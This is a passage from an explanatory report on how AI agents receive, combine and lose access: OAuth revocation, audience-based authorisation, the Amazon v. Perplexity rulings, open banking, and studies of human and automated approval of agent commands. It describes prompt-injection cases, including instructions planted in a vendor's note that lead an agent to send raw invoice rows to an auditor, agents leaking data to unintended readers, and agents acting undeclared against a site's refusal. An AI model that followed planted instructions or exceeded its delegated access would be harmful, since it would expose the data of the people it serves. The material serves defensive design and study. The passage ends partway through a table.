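According to Zhou and Zhang, A2A and MCP standardise how each endpoint is authenticated, along with coarse scopes. The reviewer's firm can therefore confirm that a request comes from the company's assistant, but not whether the manager agreed to share the draft. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues, addresses this with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and specifies what the agent may do for that user. SAGA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of later requests, so the reviewer could accept a first message from the assistant and still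 refuse a particular task.

Even with a complete record of who delegated what, agents can pass on a bad instruction. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models carry out any request that doesn't clearly break their rules, so one agent's small misunderstanding may pass through the next two unchallenged. They propose that agents learn to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. This would catch some mistakes that tokens can't, but it depends on the model's judgement.

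### Valid access, wrong audience

Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where information came from and where it can go. Tokens mostly deal with the first, so an agent with valid tokens can still disclose data to the wrong people.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives an example from a white paper by the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the agent logs in with the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent uses the officer's access to retrieve budget spreadsheets and executive salary schedules. It answers in the channel, so the analyst and everyone else there can see what the chief executive earns.

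Binding the token to one recipient wouldn't have helped, because the recipient (the token's "audience" in OAuth) is the service that accepts the token, and the problem here is who reads the answer. Naming the agent in the token would have helped only if the data holder had a separate rule for agents in shared channels.

Kolhe, who works on Okta's products for AI agents, proposes checking the readers before the agent retrieves anything. If R(p) is the set of records that person p may read and C is everyone in the channel, the agent may retrieve only the records in

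⋂ R(p) over all p in C.

The agent's token covers only this intersection, so the salary schedules never reach the model. This is safer than searching the finished answer for sensitive figures, because the model can't reveal the contents of a file it hasn't received.

The rule could make an agent much less useful in a large channel, though. Adding one intern to a channel of fifty directors would limit the agent to what the intern may read. The analyst may also be entitled to know the total budget but not individual salaries, and the total may exist only in files that also list salaries. New members can often read old messages, so checking the current members doesn't cover everyone who will see the answer. A company could avoid some of these problems by having the agent retrieve records with the analyst's permissions and reply to him privately.

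Kolhe cites four critical vulnerabilities found in 2025 in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce as evidence that the problem is common. They are weak evidence for this failure because all four required an attacker, while the officer's agent leaked the salaries by answering an ordinary question. In the ServiceNow case, the system mistook the attacker for a legitimate user, so checking the permissions of the supposed user and readers might not have stopped the attack.

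### Permissions that combine across agents

A company that reviews each agent separately may miss what two of them can do together. Suppose a finance assistant can read payroll but can't send anything outside the company. A procurement agent can't read payroll, but it can post documents to a website for suppliers. If the two agents can exchange messages, payroll figures could reach the suppliers without either agent exceeding its permissions.

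Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs before anything goes wrong. It places the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root, departments below it and individual resources further down. For two actions a and b on different resources, the distance is

d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Payroll and the supplier website belong to different departments, so only the whole company contains both, and D = 0. If payroll has a multiplier of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × ½ = 0.875. For payroll and a resource elsewhere in the finance department, D = 1 and the distance falls to about 0.22.

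The analysis links two agents if they can influence each other and the largest distance between their relevant actions is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. Influence can pass through a message or through a file that one agent writes and the other reads. Parisel treats messages as running both ways because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, which may contain planted instructions. With a threshold of 0.5, the analysis would link the finance and procurement agents, and each agent's "effective autonomy" would include the other's actions.

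The method also covers agents that approve access. If an agent can't read payroll but can approve another agent's request to read it, the agent looks harmless in a list of its data permissions.

The distances depend on how the company draws its tree and sets its multipliers, and the paper supports the theory with an illustrative example rather than a trial in a real company. A link shows only that a harmful path could exist. If many agents can message each other, a low threshold might produce more links than anyone could review. The list would still help the company decide where to block messages or require a person's approval. Surapani and colleagues identify two main gaps in existing systems: enforcement while an agent runs, and limits on combined authority.

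### The user's consent against the data holder's refusal

All these protocols assume that the data holder is willing to deal with the agent. Amazon was unwilling to deal with the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. The assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's own account. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

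Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that its agents could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to include text in each request that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

The first court to rule on this question gave priority to the data holder's refusal. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant, Comet, from Amazon. She found that Comet lacked Amazon's authorisation, whatever permission the user had given, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

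The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools on 4 August. Smith's opinion for the three-judge panel, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), considered only who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Its reasoning was narrower than The Indian Express implied in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, which called the decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

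Perplexity argued that it had never entered Amazon's systems, since its servers received only screenshots from the user's machine. It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously under instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity is responsible for the access. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

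The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. It noted that the Facebook ruling had assumed access without discussing it. It also reasoned that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct.

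The panel limited its ruling to access under the two hacking laws, on the evidence before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The ruling did not establish that a user's consent overrides a data holder's refusal. In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who lets an agent into her account may break her contract with Amazon even if nobody breaks either hacking law.

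Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The appeals court rejected Amazon's latest challenge to the August ruling on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

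*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the latest ruling removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling doesn't decide whether those claims are correct. The August decision depended on how the assistant connected to Amazon, so a version that connects differently could lead to a different result.

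Amazon has also used its terms of service against Muse, Meta's assistant, which it began blocking in September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's argument that applications which buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Amazon compares them to food delivery apps, which have the same obligation towards restaurants. It also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Muse launched, Meta said the agent can use the credentials in secure storage but can't see them.

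Users have a strong argument for being allowed to choose an agent, because the account, the address and the order belong to the customer, who could carry out every step herself. Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse. It launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon's stronger arguments concern security and the cost of dealing with undeclared agents, but the Ninth Circuit found its evidence of security risks limited. Only one of the risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon's.

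Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its power to refuse them. A shop that knows an agent is placing an order can look for unusual behaviour and investigate mistakes. But developers have little reason to identify their agents if the shop will use that information to block them.

Relying on the user's consent also requires that she can control what the agent's maker receives. A proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026 alleges that, after users switched off access to their browsing history, Perplexity's Comet browser continued to send the company the full addresses of pages they visited. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that no court had ruled on the claims and Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November.

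### What open banking does differently

European banking law has already dealt with a similar conflict. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a licensed firm may read a customer's payment account online if the customer explicitly consents, and the bank can't require the firm to sign a contract first. The firm must identify itself to the bank, access only the accounts the customer has chosen and take the data only for the service the customer requested. The bank may refuse access if it has objective evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use.

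The access also needs regular renewal. In the EU, the customer generally has to authenticate with the bank again at least every 180 days. In the UK, since 2022, she has instead had to reconfirm her consent with the outside firm every 90 days. She can withdraw consent before then. The United States adopted a comparable rule in 2024 that limits each authorisation to one year, but the regulator began reconsidering it in 2025.

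A similar law for shopping accounts would prevent Amazon from excluding every outside agent and Perplexity from hiding its own. But the banking law required banks to build and maintain access for outside firms, and it required those firms to obtain licences, which a small developer of agents might not manage. A shop could also object that its product pages and recommendations, unlike a customer's order history, are its own work, and that it shouldn't have to provide them to a competitor's agent.

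A firm that reads bank accounts only collects information, but a shopping agent also spends money. Under European open banking, permission to read an account can last for months, but the customer normally has to authenticate each payment, although some payments, such as small ones, are exempt. A shopping law could similarly let an agent compare prices and read past orders under one renewable consent, while requiring the customer to approve each purchase.

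## How is access withdrawn, and what survives withdrawal?

A right to withdraw consent, like the one in open banking, doesn't by itself stop software that already holds a working credential. Suppose the finance manager decides, partway through the quarterly report, that the assistant should lose access to the company's cloud drive. She can wait for the assistant's token to expire, or she or an administrator can withdraw access sooner, which is called revocation.

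| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Letting an access token expire | Requests with that token after the expiry time | Access with a new token, if the assistant has a refresh token |
| Revoking an access token | Requests with that token, once the drive knows about it | Access with a new token, as above |
| Deleting the grant | New tokens for this user and application | Access tokens already issued, if the drive doesn't check them with the issuer |
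| Disabling the agent's identity | The agent's own logins and new tokens for any user | Tokens already issued, and sub-agents with their own identities |
| Changing the manager's password | Software that logs in with the old password | OAuth tokens, unless the service cancels them too |

Changing the password may have no effect on the assistant, because under OAuth it never had the password.

Disabling an identity is the broadest of these steps. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls it node revocation and treats it as appropriate when somebody has stolen an agent's key, because it cancels all the agent's permissions, whoever granted them. It is excessive if the manager only wants the assistant to stop reading her files. It is also impossible if the assistant works through her browser session and has no identity of its own.

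### Revoking a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard method for revoking a token. The application sends the token to a revocation address at the authorisation server. The server checks that it issued the token to this application and then invalidates the token. This should take effect immediately, although the change may reach some of the provider's machines later than others.

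The method is mainly for tidying up, for instance when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. Lodderstedt and colleagues don't present it as a defence against stolen tokens. Only the application that received a token can revoke it this way, so a manager who no longer trusts the assistant would have to rely on the assistant's own software to send the request. She would do better to delete the grant in her drive account settings, if the drive allows that.

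Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but they are only advised to support revoking access tokens. When an application revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel those from the same grant. When an application revokes only its access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the application can then use it to get a new access token.

Services differ in how much they cancel. At Resend, an email service for developers, revoking the refresh token stops every token under the grant, according to Resend's *Revoke Token*. At ezeep, a printing service, nobody can revoke an access token. ezeep's *Token Revocation* tells applications to stop using the access token once they have revoked the refresh token, and says the access token expires within an hour. Until it expires, a thief with a copy can still use it.

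A success message doesn't prove that a token was revoked. Under RFC 7009, the server sends the same response whether it has just revoked a token or the token it received was never valid. This is reasonable, since an invalid token is useless anyway. But if a bug makes the application send only half of a token, the application will receive a success message while the full token still works.

### Tokens a service verifies alone and tokens it looks up

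Some access tokens are self-contained, so the drive can check the authorisation server's signature and read the scope and expiry time from the token without contacting that server. This check is fast and works even when the server is down. But deleting the grant doesn't change the token, so the drive will accept it until it expires, even after the manager has deleted the grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that immediate revocation would require an additional connection between the authorisation server and the service that accepts the token, for which no standard existed in 2013.

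Other tokens are references to a record at the authorisation server, so the drive has to look them up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised the look-up as RFC 7662. The drive identifies itself and sends the token. The authorisation server checks, among other things, whether the token has expired or been revoked and whether this drive may accept it, then reports whether the token is active. It can add the scopes, the user and the expiry time for an active token, but it should give no reason for an inactive one, to disclose as little as possible.

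A service can combine the two methods by verifying a self-contained token's signature itself and then asking the issuer whether the token is still active. A company therefore can't tell from a token's format how quickly revocation will take effect, and has to ask what the data holder checks.

Each look-up takes time and adds to the issuer's load, so a service may cache the answer, storing it and reusing it for a while. If the manager revokes access during that period, the drive continues to accept the token. Richer lets the system's designers choose the length of the period, but forbids caching an answer beyond the token's expiry time. Services with highly sensitive data can turn caching off.

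### Ten minutes into a 60-minute token

Suppose the assistant receives a 60-minute access token at minute 0, and the manager deletes the grant at minute 10. The authorisation server cancels the refresh token and marks the access token as revoked. How long the assistant can keep reading files depends on the drive:

- With a self-contained token and no look-up, access lasts until minute 60, which is 60 − 10 = 50 minutes after the withdrawal.
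- With look-ups cached for 60 seconds, access lasts at most another 60 seconds. This worst case occurs if the drive stored its answer just before the manager acted. If the assistant makes requests constantly, the average is about 30 seconds.

Suppose the assistant has delegated work to a reviewer, which obtained its own 60-minute token at minute 5 under a separate grant. Nobody revokes that grant, so the reviewer can read files until minute 65, which is 55 minutes after the withdrawal at minute 10. Looking up the token would not stop this, because the authorisation server would correctly report that it is active.

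| Token | Longest remaining access | Calls at 20 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's, self-contained | 50 minutes | 1,000 |
| Assistant's, looked up and cached for 60 seconds | 1 minute | 20 |
| Reviewer's own, with either kind of check | 55 minutes | 1,100 |

These figures exclude any delay in the revocation reaching all of the issuer's own machines. They also apply only if the reviewer has no refresh token. If it has one, its access continues until somebody revokes the second grant or the refresh token expires.

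The reviewer's case is realistic. Surapani and colleagues list independent credentials among the risks that sub-agents may introduce, and Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke* page warns that administrators must separately revoke tokens that a user's applications obtained under different grants. A manager who sees one assistant on her screen may not know there is a second grant to delete.

Shorter lifetimes reduce the exposure without any look-ups. If the drive's tokens lasted five minutes, the assistant could use a self-contained token for at most five minutes after withdrawal. It would have to refresh its token twelve times an hour instead of once, and the authorisation server would have to be available each time. This seems worthwhile for an agent that can read a thousand files in 50 minutes, but the data holder usually sets the lifetime, not the company that uses the agent.

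### Security signals between providers

A standard now exists for the connection that RFC 7009 lacked. The OpenID Foundation approved three final specifications on 2 September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that one defines how providers deliver security messages to each other, one covers changes to sessions, and one covers changes to account security.

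*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages about sessions. Suppose somebody steals the manager's laptop and her company's identity provider ends her session. The provider signs a "session revoked" message that identifies the session, or the user and device together, and sends it to the drive. The drive verifies the signature, finds the matching sessions and can end them before their tokens expire. The message can include both the time of the revocation and the time the message was issued, so the drive can calculate how long ago the session was revoked.

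A "credential change" message can report a new password in the same way. The service that receives it decides how to respond, and may require the user to log in again or let her keep part of her access, according to a white paper by SGNL, a company that works on these standards.

The profile doesn't specify what should happen to the manager's assistant. None of its eight message types is specifically for a withdrawn OAuth grant, and an assistant with a refresh token can keep working after the user's session ends. The identity provider and the drive's operator therefore have to agree whether a message about the manager's session or password also cancels her assistant's tokens.

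Two services may both follow the standards and still be unable to exchange the message a company needs. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, July 2026 draft) requires a service to support at least one of three uses: ended sessions, changed credentials, or changes in a device's compliance with security rules. An identity provider that reports only device changes and a drive that responds only to ended sessions would both meet this requirement.

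Speed also varies, because the sender can push each message as it arises or wait for the recipient to collect it. The draft's default is collection unless the recipient requests otherwise. A drive that checks for messages every five minutes could receive notice of a revocation five minutes late, which is still much better than the 50 minutes in the example.

### Withdrawing one link in a chain

A company may want to end one delegation without disabling every agent that received work through it. Suppose the finance assistant and a procurement assistant have each allowed the same reviewer to read the supplier ledger, and the reviewer has passed this permission to a checking agent at another firm. The manager then withdraws the finance assistant's delegation to the reviewer.

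One simple method cancels access for the reviewer and every agent below it, but this would interrupt the procurement work, which nobody wanted to stop. Another cancels access only for agents in the company's own records. If the reviewer had no second source of permission, this method would correctly cut off the reviewer but miss the checking agent at the other firm.

Liu and colleagues propose that an agent should keep its access as long as one valid path of delegations remains. Let G be the network of delegations and e the one that the manager withdraws. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a trusted starting point, such as the company, can reach through valid delegations. The agents that should lose access are

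T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

The backslash means "without", so T contains the agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example, T is empty because the reviewer and the checking agent still have a path through the procurement assistant. The proof behind the rule covers one permission at a time. The procurement assistant's delegation preserves the reviewer's access to the supplier ledger, but not to payroll records that only the finance assistant shared.

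The calculation can go wrong when a company withdraws several delegations together. Suppose both assistants' delegations to the reviewer end at once. If the software calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, it finds a surviving path both times and cancels nobody's access, although neither path still exists. It has to remove the whole set R of withdrawn delegations before checking:

T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R).

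In tests on random networks, the shortcut failed in an average of 21% of cases, leaving at least one agent with access it should have lost. Companies are most likely to withdraw many delegations together during a security incident, when this error would be most harmful.

VERA, the system built on this rule, lets each firm verify the result without asking a central server. The organisation that delegates access signs the delegation, and the recipient's organisation signs a full list of the delegations it has accepted. If someone left the procurement assistant's delegation out of the evidence to make the reviewer look disconnected, a firm could detect the omission from the list. Firms check the evidence when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call, and the check took less than half a second for a network of 2,000 agents.

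The researchers compared the methods on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the correct result in 35.7% of cases, and cancelling only within one organisation did so in 49.0%. Cancelling everything below wrongly cut off the agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid path.

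VERA was correct in all 1,960 cases, but the researchers used its own rule to define a correct result. The other methods' failure rates are more informative, though they depend on workflows the researchers chose. A smaller check on public code suggests the problem isn't confined to those workflows. In 18 networks taken from other developers' LangGraph applications, cancelling everything below the point of withdrawal would have been wrong for 54.9% of the delegations.

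The rule suits a company in which either assistant may authorise the reviewer alone. It would be wrong if company policy required both to agree, because losing either approval should then end the reviewer's access. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) covers both policies by recording every minimal set of grants that is enough for access. If F is the finance grant and P is the procurement grant, the record is {{F}, {P}} when either is enough and {{F, P}} when the reviewer needs both. When the manager withdraws F, the system discards every set that contains it. The reviewer keeps access under the first policy because {P} remains, but loses it under the second because no set remains.

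VERA also leaves open how notice of a revocation reaches each firm. Liu and colleagues suggest that whoever builds this mechanism should plan for v(TTL + δ) operations under outdated permissions, where v is the rate of operations, TTL is how long a permission stays valid without a new check, and δ is the delay in delivering the notice. For an agent that makes 20 calls a minute, a one-minute cache and a 15-second delay give 20 × 1.25 = 25 calls under outdated permissions. A company could use this figure to decide whether an agent that makes payments needs a check before every call.

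### What revocation cannot undo

Suppose the assistant has already passed its message for the auditor to the mail service, which has queued it. The manager then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the assistant's program close. All three steps succeed, but the mail service still sends the message because it checked the token when it accepted the message and doesn't check again.

Zhu and Wang use a similar case to explain why none of these steps proves that an agent's work has stopped. In both the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, cancelling a task is only a request, and the work may already be too far along to stop. When a program closes, one process has ended, but scheduled jobs and sub-agents may still be running elsewhere. Revoking a token stops new requests that use it, but not necessarily work that a service has already accepted or credentials derived from the token.

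The proposed solution is to check permission again just before an action takes effect. After the company withdraws a grant, each participating service sets up a "fence", a point after which it refuses any action that depends on that grant. The service also reports the actions it accepted earlier and any work it handed to another service. The company receives confirmation that the work has stopped only if all these reports agree. If one is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the company waits.

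The fences must also cover shared agents. If the reviewer keeps its access through the procurement assistant, it might use that access to finish the finance assistant's cancelled job. Zhu and Wang therefore require the system to move any continuing work explicitly to a grant that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one. This requirement determines which jobs may continue among the agents that VERA's rule allows to keep working.

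The protocol gave the expected result in all 17 test scenarios. Late actions went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew the grant, and the services rejected them once fences were in place. However, the tests involved no real service providers. A mail company that offers no way to block or query a queued message couldn't take part, so the manager would get an indeterminate result and, for now, would have to check the outbox herself.

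Copied data is harder to recover than a queued message. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can outlast access to its source. When the manager deletes the grant, the drive stops serving the ledger, but it can't delete the copy the assistant saved or the figures the assistant sent to a hosted analysis service. She has to ask that service to delete the figures and trust that it does.

The agent's memory can hold another copy of the data. If the assistant wrote last quarter's losses into a notes file, as OpenClaw does with MEMORY.md, revoking the assistant's drive token leaves the file unchanged. Figures may also remain in the conversation history, and the model could repeat them in a later task for someone with no right to see the ledger. To prevent this, the manager would have to end the conversation and delete the history and the notes. Labels like those in FIDES could help her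 find the copies, but only within the system that tracks the labels.

Revocation doesn't reverse completed actions. A delivered report stays in the auditor's inbox, and a deleted file stays deleted unless the drive keeps backups. Withdrawing access in the middle of an action can also leave it unclear whether the action was completed. If the connection ends before the mail service confirms delivery, the manager doesn't know whether the auditor has the report, so she should check before sending it again.

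### What products let users withdraw

Michael and Roesner also tested withdrawal in their walkthroughs of commercial agents. They withdrew the permission they had granted, repeated the task to see whether the agent failed, and checked whether the menus showed the change.

Researchers found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw access to a folder, including permission to delete files in it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. A warning in the app had suggested that starting a new task would remove it. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently end access only through the operating system's controls, if available, or by uninstalling the app.

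Anthropic may have changed Cowork since the tests in May and June 2026. Users can check their own version by reopening an old session and asking it to list the files in the folder.

The commercial agents nevertheless did better than research systems at letting users change or revoke permissions after setting them. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly allow this, including AC4A, Progent and MiniScope. MiniScope and one other of the six allow changes only between sessions, so a user couldn't withdraw a permission during a long task. Two further proposals learn from each decision to allow or deny an action, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse this learning.

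Some of the other proposals might allow withdrawal without describing it, and a prototype can test a security idea without a full settings page. The omission still matters for those papers' results. A system that turns one approval into a lasting rule will interrupt users less often, but a mistaken approval will last longer if they can't withdraw it.

The problem probably extends beyond Cowork. Michael and Roesner report that Zhang and Wang's survey of web agents also found missing or deceptive revocation options. A user who disconnects an agent in its own app should therefore also check the data holder's list of connected applications, if it has one. If the agent is still listed, the grant probably still exists.

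Companies need a way to withdraw access for many employees at once. Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, offers this for suspected security incidents. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, an administrator can revoke the organisation's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens from the settings page without contacting support. The revocation covers the administrator's own connections and those made through Buildkite's remote MCP server, which AI agents can use. Affected integrations stop working until users authorise them again.

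The control doesn't affect personal API tokens, browser sessions, OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens, or access to other organisations. It also doesn't affect "agent tokens", but these belong to the programs that run Buildkite's builds, not to AI agents. An AI agent would therefore keep its access if an employee had set it up with a personal API token or if it worked through her logged-in browser.

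The revocation runs in the background, so some tokens may keep working after an administrator confirms it. It also doesn't block new authorisations, so an employee whose agent stops working could reconnect it a few minutes later, before anyone has found out whether that agent caused the incident.

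## Do people judge permission requests well?

Researchers studied how well people judge permission requests on phones long before language models could run commands. Android used to list an app's permissions on a screen before installation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to the list or understood it. That finding is dated, because Android has for years asked for sensitive permissions when an app first needs them. An agent's request is harder to judge than an app's, because the user has to work out what a command will do and whether the task requires it.

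### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97%. It didn't explain the rise, which could come from better models, different users or a different way of counting. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they are asked to approve too often.

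Many users also arrange not to be asked. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude Code run certain Bash commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command at all. Another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete or upload files. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly half had allowed practically any command, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter had. In addition, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash.

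Users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an earlier Anthropic study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to supervise the agent generally instead of approving each step. That works when the agent makes a coding mistake, but interrupting it can't undo an email it has already sent.

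### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, s the share of safe requests that users approve, and u the share of dangerous ones they approve. Then

approval rate = (1 − p) · s + p · u.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users approve 97% of the safe ones. The overall approval rate is then 96.9% if they refuse every dangerous request and 97.0% if they approve every one. The published approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how often users approve dangerous requests, which is the number that matters for safety.

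The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a plan can be wrong in many ways unrelated to security, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a better version. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene while an agent works. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users who reject many plans are evidently reading them, but they may be checking for quality rather than security.

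Standing permissions are better evidence that people don't want to review commands, but they don't show that this preference is a mistake. Someone who runs the agent in a sandbox with no valuable data may reasonably allow everything.

### One dangerous command per session

Measuring u directly requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic arranged this in a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval caused no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions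 with those of auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer caught 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
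|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, about 5%. Requiring both approvals would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937 and still let 110 through.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but that may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

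Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts from their own work, or they may not have understood the commands. Sending people fewer prompts would probably help, but given these figures, it wouldn't make their decisions reliable.

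### How far to trust the result

With 1,053 testers, sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The doubts are about the set-up.

Anthropic was about to make the automated reviewer the default, and it designed the comparison that supported the change. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small design choices to explain, but the choice of commands could matter a great deal. The post calls them "clearly dangerous" without listing them. An automated reviewer should do well on commands that are dangerous in any project. But the user may know better than any reviewer whether to delete a particular folder, because that depends on what the folder contains and what the user wants.

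The testers had no such knowledge. They were working on unfamiliar code, had nothing of their own to lose, and could reasonably assume that a command in a test environment would do no lasting damage. A developer whose own database was at risk might check more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, although the true rate would have to be far higher to come near 89%.

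Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether a few people are always careful or many people are careful occasionally. If the first is true, a company could assign its important approvals to those few people. Anthropic itself wrote in March that for someone who manually approves every action with care, the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression".

Finally, the experiment counts only missed dangers. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the rate at which it blocks safe commands has to be measured separately. Anthropic had reported in March that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. Anthropic reports no equivalent figure for the testers, so it is unclear whether the 143 who refused had recognised the danger or were refusing safe commands as well.

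Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about agent security, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the automated reviewer let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### What happens when the prompt shows more

Hossain and colleagues measured both kinds of error in people. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests to approve or deny, six of them unsafe.

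Their main example resembles the finance manager's report. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the mail tool, and the file has an ordinary name, so a prompt that shows only this step gives her no reason to refuse. To recognise the problem, she would need to know how the agent made the file.

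The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

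| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
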